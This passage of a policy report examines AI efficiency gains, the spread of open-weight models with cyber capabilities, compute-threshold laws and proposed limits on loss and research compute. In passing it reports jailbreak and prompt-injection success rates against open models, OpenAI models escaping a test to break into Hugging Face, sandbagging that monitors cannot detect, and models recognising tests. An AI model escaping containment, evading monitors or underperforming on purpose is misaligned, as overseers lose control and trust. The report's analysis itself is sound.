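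Monitors should also improve as base models do, which is Kaplan's answer to OpenAI's concern. A stronger monitor can notice subtler signs in the text and understand complicated actions better. That helps most when the harm is visible in what the model does, such as deleting files. It helps less when a developer needs to know the model's reasons, such as whether it did badly on a test on purpose, because even a stronger monitor can't recover reasons the model doesn't write down.

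Pachocki doesn't seem to expect better readers to be enough. Pachocki's November proposal, which Davidmanheim quotes, would keep limits on loss in place until developers reached a concrete monitoring milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors.

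## Who can misuse AI when strong models run on cheap hardware?

A developer can monitor a model only while it runs on servers the developer controls. There, the developer can also screen requests with separate programs, ban abusive accounts, fix weak safeguards and withdraw the model. Publishing the weights permanently removes these options, a risk that AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes.

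Efficiency gains further weaken supervision. The largest open models usually run on rented servers, whose owners could notice suspicious use. Once an equally capable model fits on a private computer, no outside company can see what people do with it. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* argues that this ends any chance of detecting when someone uses a model to work on chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

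### How long do cyber capabilities take to spread?

The best measurements come from cybersecurity, where software can check whether an attack worked. Epoch AI combines such tests into a cyber version of its capability index, though some scores come from only a few tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a score of 160 for GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. That falls between GPT-5.4 (157), released in March 2026, and GPT-5.5 (162), released in April. GLM-5.3, the best open model in October, was therefore six to seven months behind the closed frontier, which had reached 171.

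The lag was shorter for GLM-5.3. Z.ai announced the model on August 14 and held back the weights for two weeks of safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The lag was about five months, counted to the end of August. Epoch AI puts the average lag for general capability at four months.

AISI tested earlier models on 70 short cyber tasks, where Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. In AISI's simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released almost seven months before it. AISI considers this result weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months.

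AISI also warned that its results didn't predict whether open models would match the large jump that GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview made in April. By Epoch AI's measure, GLM-5.3 nearly matched GPT-5.5 about four months later.

### What actually runs on cheap hardware?

The open models with the strongest hacking skills don't fit on a home computer. GLM-5.3 has about 700 billion parameters, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), and Kimi K3 has four times as many. Even at 4 bits per parameter, GLM-5.3 would need about 350 gigabytes of memory and Kimi K3 about 1.4 terabytes.

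Renting access to a model costs little, though. AISI estimates that, at the developers' list prices, a network attack using 100 million tokens costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, compared with $85 for the Claude models it tested. An attacker who can pay for a hosted model therefore has little need for expensive hardware, but has to trust the host not to monitor what they do with it.

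Using data through August 2025, Epoch AI estimates that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 can run models that match the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. The range is wide because the lag depends on the benchmark. The July 2025 version of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 53 on Artificial Analysis's index, just above the 52 of OpenAI's o1, which came out almost eight months earlier. But it still trailed o1 on graduate-level science questions, 71% to 75%. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be longer.

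A newer record follows the best open model that runs on the most expensive MacBook Pro, which had 128 gigabytes of memory throughout. In *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), the top score on the same company's index, recalculated for its latest version, rises from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026:

| Date | Best model that fits | Score |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Llama 3 70B | 10 |
| October 2024 | Qwen 2.5 72B | 16 |
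| March 2025 | Llama 3.3 70B | 14 |
| October 2025 | gpt-oss-120B | 33 |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 47 |

The jump to 33 came from a mixture-of-experts model that has only 5.1 billion active parameters, so a laptop can run it quickly. DeepSeek-V4-Flash fits in memory because a volunteer compressed most of its experts to about 2 bits per weight.

These scores are for the full-precision models on company servers. The post estimates that 4-bit compression typically lowers the score by 1 to 3 points and that the 2-bit version loses somewhat more. The post reports that the index score doubles every 10.7 months and calls this a doubling of intelligence, but a score of 20 doesn't mean twice the intelligence of a score of 10.

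A top-end laptop isn't cheap either, but the runner-up in May 2026, Qwen3.6 27B, needs much less memory. It scored 46 and takes up 15 gigabytes when quantized to 4 bits, so it would fit on a good gaming graphics card.

None of this measures hacking ability. On AISI's simulated network, the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from seven months earlier that was already behind the cyber frontier. The compressed Flash version is probably weaker still. It would also be slow on a laptop, taking 23 days to write 100 million tokens at 50 tokens a second, though much of an agent's token use is reading, which is faster.

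### What safety evaluations of open models have found

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have done much of the public testing. CAISI examined DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and GLM-5.2 in July 2026 (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). The two institutes tested Kimi K3 together (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The table's GLM-5.3 results come from the security firm Irregular, as reported in AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), and from *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* by Anthropic's Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026).

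| Model | Cyber capability | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (V3.1 for capability, R1-0528 for safeguards) | Best US model solved over 20% more cyber tasks | Complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, against 8% for US models |
| GLM-5.2 | 21% on a test of building exploits, against 57% for Mythos Preview | Refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but none of ten exploit-building tasks |
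| Kimi K3 | Completed the simulated network attack in 1 of 10 attempts, against 6 or 7 for the best closed models | Did not prevent exploit building or attacks |
| GLM-5.3 | Completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once | Simple techniques got past them in 64% to 100% of simulated tests |

Resistance to manipulation seems to have improved. CAISI found that prompt injection was 12 times as likely to work on agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model as on those built on US frontier models, but none of the publicly known prompt injection attacks worked on GLM-5.2.

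But GLM-5.2's results also show the limits of refusals. The model usually refused when a request stated a criminal purpose, but it built exploits when the request didn't. Security professionals also build exploits to test their own systems, so the request alone doesn't always show who is asking. A company that runs its own model can check its customers' identities, and Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders.

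Capability has grown quickly. In November 2025, CAISI found Kimi K2 Thinking only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in cybersecurity. Eight months later, Kimi K3 completed a simulated network attack. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that at the end of 2025 every publicly evaluated model scored zero on CyScenarioBench, a suite of long attack scenarios. Closed models began solving some of the scenarios in early 2026, and Kimi K3 has since solved some too.

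Kimi K3's results were also somewhat reassuring. In 41 tasks, it never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, running an attacker's own code, while the best closed models averaged 20. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests on this basis that alarm about open models may exceed the threat.

GLM-5.3 weakened that argument within weeks. Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Fasano and colleagues work for a competitor of Z.ai, but Epoch AI's controlled test supports their view that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the model built working exploits for six versions of Firefox at about $1,000 each. It worked out the flaws from fixes that Firefox's developers had written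 but users had not yet received.

These tests differ from real attacks because the simulated network had no human defenders and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. Evidence on biology is more limited. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often than US models did, but it measured only how willing the models were to answer and how detailed their answers were, not whether the answers were correct.

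### Can developers make safeguards harder to remove?

Post-training adds refusals to a model that already has the dangerous knowledge, so anyone with the weights can often undo the refusals by modifying the weights further. CAISI therefore treats its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2.

Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data is more promising. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues did this for biology with models of 6.9 billion parameters. The models did no worse on unrelated tasks. They also withstood up to 300 million tokens of further training on the missing material, far more than earlier safeguards had. That is still a small amount of training, so a well-funded group might get further. The filtered models could also use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt, which a search tool could do automatically.

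Filtering training data should work better for rare facts than for general skills. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous pathogens, but a model that is good at programming has already learned much of what it needs to find software flaws. K3.1 Pro, for example, stayed good at exploiting flaws after Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from part of its training.

### Using the delay to prepare

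Policy researcher Helen Toner draws a practical conclusion from all this. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), calls the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide spread an "adaptation buffer". During that time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. The buffer can be written as:

buffer = date of wide access − date when the danger became foreseeable

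Toner is responding to a proposal to keep dangerous models away from terrorists indefinitely by tracking chips, guarding weights and building in safeguards. Frontier models are fairly easy to monitor because they need enormous amounts of compute. But a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, gets cheaper every year. Toner compares this to a world where nuclear weapons needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land. The Knight First Amendment Institute also notes that nuclear controls were costly but partly enforceable because weapons depend on enriched uranium.

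Toner would use the time to strengthen critical infrastructure, screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues make a similar case in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They argue that limiting the spread of AI gets harder as the number of developers grows, and that such limits also block useful applications.

Toner's approach still leaves room for delaying releases. Z.ai's two-week wait added roughly a tenth to GLM-5.3's five-month lag. Better forecasts would also lengthen the buffer, by moving the second date in the formula earlier. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models' cyber risks, but it doesn't cover open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

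#### What faster efficiency gains do to the buffer

An open-weight developer with a hundredth of the training compute that a dangerous capability first required would reach that capability after 4.2 years if efficiency improves 3× a year, after two years at 10×, and after one year at 100×. Distillation would shorten these times.

Defenders benefit from faster progress too, and they get the strongest models first. Fasano and colleagues report that organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before GLM-5.3 arrived. But finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until the software's developers write a fix and users install it. The Firefox test shows that an open model can exploit a flaw after the fix is written but before users install it.

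Whether faster gains help attackers or defenders depends on how much of the defenders' work AI can speed up. AI can find software flaws and draft fixes in hours, but a hospital may need months to replace equipment that no longer gets updates. Toner concedes that very fast progress might leave too little time, especially if several new threats arrive at once. AISI's measurements suggest that the time for cyber defence has already shrunk by a few months, though its 2026 figures cover only two open models.

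### The benefits of open access, and the evidence of harm so far

Open models also help defenders. When agents from an OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, US models declined to help investigate, according to Axios. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says in a Next Web report that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI calls this overstated in the same report, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

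Open weights also let a clinic analyse patient records without sending them to an AI company, and the company can't later change or withdraw the clinic's copy of the model. Independent safety research depends on open weights too. Schreiber and Goldstein needed them to train 12 different models on insecure code, and Kadadekar needed them to compare compressed versions.

Open weights also spread power, because they keep a few companies from deciding alone who may use AI and for what. The largest models still need expensive servers, so this benefit goes mainly to organisations that can afford to run or rent them. Efficient small models extend both the benefit and the risk of misuse to individuals.

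The evidence of harm so far is mixed. More than 100,000 software flaws had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, but attackers exploited only about 1.4% of them, much the same share as before. These figures come from the security firm VulnCheck, and Clubic reported them in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). Because the share held steady while the total doubled, the number of exploited flaws also roughly doubled, from under 700 to about 1,400. The figures don't measure how much damage each attack did.

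Data in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026) indicate that incidents stayed flat after the release of Claude Fable 5. GLM-5.3's weights had been public for at most six weeks when that issue appeared on October 8, so the data mainly cover a period when the strongest hacking models still ran on supervised servers.

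## Can safety rules based on training compute still work?

California, New York and the European Union all use training compute to decide which AI models need the strictest oversight. As efficiency improves, developers can reach a given capability with less compute, so strong models can fall outside rules meant to cover them.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

A developer can calculate training compute before a model exists. For a planned model with 200 billion active parameters and 40 trillion training tokens, the 6ND rule gives 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer can't test for hacking skill until the model exists, and by then employees may be using it or someone may have stolen it.

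Large training runs are also hard to hide. At the rate DeepSeek reported for V3, 10^26 FLOP takes about 85 million chip-hours, or more than 19,000 chips running for six months. At 700 watts each, the chips alone would draw about 14 megawatts. An auditor can check a developer's reported compute against chip purchases, cloud bills and electricity use.

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler make the standard case that compute is the best available first filter because it correlates with capability and outsiders can verify it early. They also say that compute alone should not determine which precautions a developer has to take.

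### What the thresholds trigger

| Law | Training compute | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework. |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | From January 1, 2027, large developers must publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours. |
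| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. |

The planned model in the example would fall under the EU's rules but not California's. Compute is known early, so the EU Act can require a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. The developer can then argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it is capable enough or has enough users.

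DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an efficient model, used about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP in pretraining, which is 3% below the EU threshold and less than a tenth of California's. Reinforcement learning may well have pushed its total training compute past the EU threshold.

In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter California bill, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. SB 53, which he signed a year later, has the same 10^26 threshold, but it requires a state agency to recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update its definitions. California has also released next steps on mandatory safety standards, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

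### How fast a fixed threshold goes out of date

If a capability needs C operations today and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the time until it needs only T operations is:

years = ln(C/T) / ln g

The table applies this to a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP. The last column assumes the capability needed that much in September 2025, when Newsom signed SB 53. The yearly gains of 3×, 6× and 16× are estimates from earlier sections.

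| Yearly efficiency gain | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough | Compute needed in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 2.1 years | 2.7 × 10^25 |
| 6× | 1.3 years | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 16× | 0.8 years | 3.7 × 10^24 |

The 16× estimate measures the rate of catch-up, which is the relevant rate for a law meant to monitor a known danger. Once one developer has shown that a model can attack a company network, regulators need to know how soon others can train such a model without crossing the compute threshold.

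If a law is meant to cover only the strongest models of the day, efficiency gains don't necessarily undermine it. Leading developers could use the compute they save to train more capable models and keep crossing the law's compute threshold. SB 53's threshold depends on the assumption that they will, which Anthropic's disclosures put in doubt.

### What a count of training operations leaves out

SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (RL) towards a model's total training compute, so a developer can't avoid the law by moving compute from pretraining to RL. But RL can add far more capability per operation than pretraining. Post-training accounts for most of o3's lead over GPT-4o, so two models with similar training compute can differ greatly in what they can do. RL compute is also harder to estimate from outside, because the 6ND rule doesn't include the compute used to generate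 attempts that the developer discards.

A distilled model with 30 billion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens takes 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, even if its teacher took a hundred times as much. The EU Act's recitals also count compute spent on generating synthetic data, but a teacher with 100 billion active parameters needs only 2 × 10^23 FLOP to generate a trillion tokens, which adds 6% to the distilled model's total. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had a separate test for distilled models, based on a compute cost of $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on condition of amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

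**Inference compute.** A model can also become more capable after training if it reasons for longer or makes more attempts. For example, gpt-oss-20b solves nearly twice as many competition problems at its high reasoning setting as at its low one, but its status under a training compute threshold is the same at both.

### Anthropic's case for a lower threshold

In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed how little compute most of its recent models had taken. Sam McCandlish said at the time that this mattered for regulation because a 10^26 threshold misses capable models. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has favoured a 10^25 threshold for large developers since June.

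Anthropic probably remains a "frontier developer" under SB 53, since its largest models may have used more than 10^26 FLOP. But the duty to report on a new model applies only to models above that threshold. Anthropic publishes system cards for its smaller models anyway, but a less careful company could legally publish nothing about its own.

Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would help only briefly. If efficiency improves 6× a year, the change would roughly make up for the gains since Newsom signed the law, and another 1.3 years of progress would cancel the benefit. Lawmakers would have to keep lowering the threshold by the same factor every year, using an efficiency estimate that researchers dispute.

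A lower threshold would also cover many more developers. At DeepSeek's reported cost per operation, a training run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $17 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. Such a company would avoid the heaviest duties under SB 53's revenue test. Anthropic's position may also suit its business, since it already does much of what the law requires and some of its competitors may not.

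#### Would it have covered the Hugging Face break-in?

McCandlish also said that the 10^26 threshold had left the break-in at Hugging Face outside the rules. OpenAI's models had escaped a test to carry out the break-in in the summer of 2026. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the incident, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

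The compute threshold may not be why SB 53 didn't apply to the hack. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the hack did not meet the law's "reporting threshold", which could mean either the compute threshold or the law's definition of a critical safety incident.

The law's definition of a reportable incident is narrow. It covers stolen model weights or loss of control only if someone is injured or killed. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The only other case is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that increases catastrophic risk. A break-in at another company that injures nobody doesn't clearly fit any of these. Lowering the compute threshold might therefore have changed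 nothing, and broadening the definition would have been a surer remedy.

### Does compute still work as a first filter?

Regulators can still use training compute to decide which models to examine. Almost no model trained with 10^22 FLOP needs a government review, and a threshold spares thousands of small developers from having to show that their models are safe. Including some harmless models is acceptable if the next step is only a notification or a test. Missing dangerous ones is a bigger problem, which favours a low threshold with light duties over a high one with heavy duties.

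International agreements depend more on compute than domestic laws do, because they rely on monitoring every cluster of chips large enough to train a dangerous model. backslashN called the Anthropic figures "really bad news" for most such proposals. One of them, Plan A, would make algorithmic progress public because monitors would be watching every cluster that could use it. If dangerous models need less compute than was assumed, publishing better methods helps people with unmonitored clusters. In a reply, 2001zhaozhao concludes that secret projects would be easier than was modelled in Plan A, so a pause could not last as long.

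Vladimir Nesov replied that the consequences depend on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. He guesses that Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that methods found since then save a factor of three, so training an equally strong model would still take 10^26 FLOP, or about 19,000 chips running for six months. Saving another factor of ten would reduce this to 10^25 FLOP, or about 1,900 chips for the same period, which would be much easier to hide.

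A draft agreement that MIRI published in 2025 would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require owners to register any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. At DeepSeek's rate, 16 chips would need about six years to reach 10^24 FLOP. The draft would also restrict research into more efficient training, because such research would gradually make a fixed compute limit ineffective.

### Testing models or regulating companies

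Capability tests measure what lawmakers care about, and better training methods can't make them obsolete. If a model can carry out a simulated network attack, its training compute hardly matters. But testers can only run them once the model has been trained, and they may fail to draw out its full ability. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Tests therefore work best as a second step, for models that an easy-to-apply filter has already picked out.

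A government also has to decide how much to trust a developer's own tests. California's law lets companies design their own safety practices but gives public bodies a role in checking their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes this approach and says California still has to settle questions such as which companies to cover. California's answers will matter elsewhere, since New York and Illinois have also passed laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

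Another option is to regulate companies instead of models. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), and suggested annual spending on AI research and development as one possible test of which companies to cover. Such a rule would apply to everything a large developer does, including small models, unreleased models and heavy use of inference compute. Anthropic spends billions of dollars on compute, so it would stay covered however efficient its training became.

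A spending test can miss a small company with an efficient model, and it would miss someone who downloads a strong open-weight model and removes its safeguards. A law could apply to developers that cross either a spending or a compute threshold. This would cover rich companies and large training runs, but still not people who modify an open model cheaply.

### Limits based on pretraining loss

Jakub Pachocki's proposal for "common limits" is about when developers should stop, rather than whom to regulate. Developers would agree on a capability level, measured by pretraining loss and other metrics, and not exceed it until they reached a specific safety milestone.

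Unlike a limit on compute, a limit on loss accounts for improvements in data and methods. A developer that learns to train the same base model with a tenth of the compute still reaches the limit at the same point. Developers can also measure loss before RL starts, and it doesn't saturate as quickly as ordinary benchmarks. The commenter Tenobrus, whom Mowshowitz quotes, considers loss a much better basis for limits than compute alone because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency.

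Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. 机器之心 describes all three.

#### Loss misses the gains from RL

A limit slightly below o3's loss would have blocked GPT-4.5 but not o3, which is more capable. Developers could keep improving their models through RL without crossing the limit.

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) of the AI Futures Project reply that this makes the proposal incomplete, not harmful. Developers could add limits on post-training later, and Pachocki's wording already allows for other measurements. But Larsen and colleagues also think that today's base models may be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. If they are right, developers who adopted a loss limit and stopped there would leave a serious gap.

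#### Developers can make loss look worse at little cost

A developer could raise a model's measured loss without weakening the finished product by lowering the learning rate less at the end of training, adding a second training objective, or leaving the model badly suited to the format of the test text. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so a high one does the developer almost no harm. To look weak on a broad capability index, however, a developer has to sell a worse product or lie about its results.

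Larsen and colleagues give the example of a capable model that never writes the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite on any text that contains one, because the loss for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. A milder version would be harder to notice. Suppose one token makes up 1% of the test text and a model would normally give it a probability of 50%. If training pushes that down to one in a million, the average loss rises by:

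0.01 × (ln 0.5 − ln 0.000001) ≈ 0.13

That is nearly as much as OpenAI's loss fell between GPT-4o and GPT-6.2 Astra, and a short round of further training could probably reverse it.

Larsen and colleagues expect auditors to catch blatant cases by reading the training code and data, or by training the model briefly to bring out hidden ability. They admit that some cases are unclear. For example, a developer might have good reasons to change its tokenizer or train a model to predict several tokens at once, and either could change the loss.

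#### A limit could push developers towards heavy RL

Kaplan expects a limit to lead developers to train smaller base models and use much more RL, which could produce worse behaviour. They could even move ordinary next-token prediction into the RL stage, where it would not count toward the limit.

Kaplan accepts Pachocki's point that better base models can hide more of their reasoning, but considers it more dangerous to restrict pretraining while leaving RL unrestricted. The misalignment scores of four Claude models are weak evidence for that view. A joint limit on pretraining and RL would address both concerns, but progress in RL can't be measured as simply as progress in pretraining.

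#### Unused progress could build up

Larsen and colleagues raise another problem, which they call overhang. Researchers would keep finding better methods during a pause, and developers would save them for later. If efficiency improved 6× in a year, a developer could start the next year with a training run that used six times the effective compute of the last one it was allowed. Someone could also steal the methods and use them before the pause ended.

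They still think the limit would help, because time gained now is valuable even if some of the delayed progress happens rapidly later, and because developers might lift the limit gradually or not at all. They would support the proposal more strongly if it also restricted research into better pretraining methods. They also want a neutral third party to judge compliance, which Pachocki's proposal doesn't specify, and think such a party could easily assemble a shared test set.

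Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with capability scores after training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI research is done by AI. Independent evaluators inside the companies would also test unreleased models. Lorica (2026) likewise argues in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that progress in monitoring and AI's share of the research deserve at least as much attention as model performance. A combination is harder to game than loss alone, but developers would first have to agree on what to do when the measures conflict.

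### Limits on research compute

A frontier developer uses only a small part of its compute for any single final training run. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) therefore propose limiting the share of a developer's total compute that goes to making AI more capable. This share includes experiments, data generation and RL as well as pretraining, so a developer gains nothing by splitting up a run or moving work between stages. In their example, the share falls from 66% to 20%, while 51% of compute goes to serving customers.

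Each company would record every job on its chips, classify it and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check. It would also describe about 30 projects, chosen at random in proportion to their compute, from the research it says does not advance capabilities. If 10% of the compute reported for that research secretly went to capabilities work, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one disguised project. If only 2% did, the chance would be 45%. The auditor would still have to recognise the project from its description.

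Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method would not work against a company determined to cheat, which could misclassify projects or run experiments on unreported chips. They think stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%. Even if that means six percentage points, the error is small compared with a cut from 66% to 20%.

California's legislature is considering a similar idea. State senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27 on December 7, 2026. It would require large developers to publish independently verified monthly reports on how they divide their compute, and would cap the compute used to build more capable systems, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *RTFB* that the bill would set minimum spending on safety and security and make developers wait before using new models for AI research.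 Mowshowitz endorses the bill but says that a year earlier the risk of bad implementation would have seemed too great.

#### Would less compute slow algorithmic progress?

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), MIRI's Peter Barnett listed 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute researchers had needed to develop each one. About half would still have been possible under either a cap equal to GPT-2's training compute or a limit of eight H100 chips. Barnett concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

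However, half of the improvements may not account for half of the progress. Gundlach and colleagues found that two large changes produced most of the efficiency gain from 2012 to 2023, and that the benefit of the largest grew with scale. A researcher limited to eight chips might invent such a method without discovering how valuable it is. But Barnett counted the compute researchers actually used, and they might have managed with less under a cap.

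AI systems that do research could weaken a cap further. Cutting capabilities research from 66% to 20% of a developer's compute leaves it with 30% of its original compute. If AI raised research labour to 100 times today's level, then under the earlier formula for research speed, progress would run at 0.6 times today's speed if labour substitutes poorly for compute, 5.5 times if moderately well, and 28 times if well. In the last two cases, a regulator would have to limit the use of AI in research as well as the compute.
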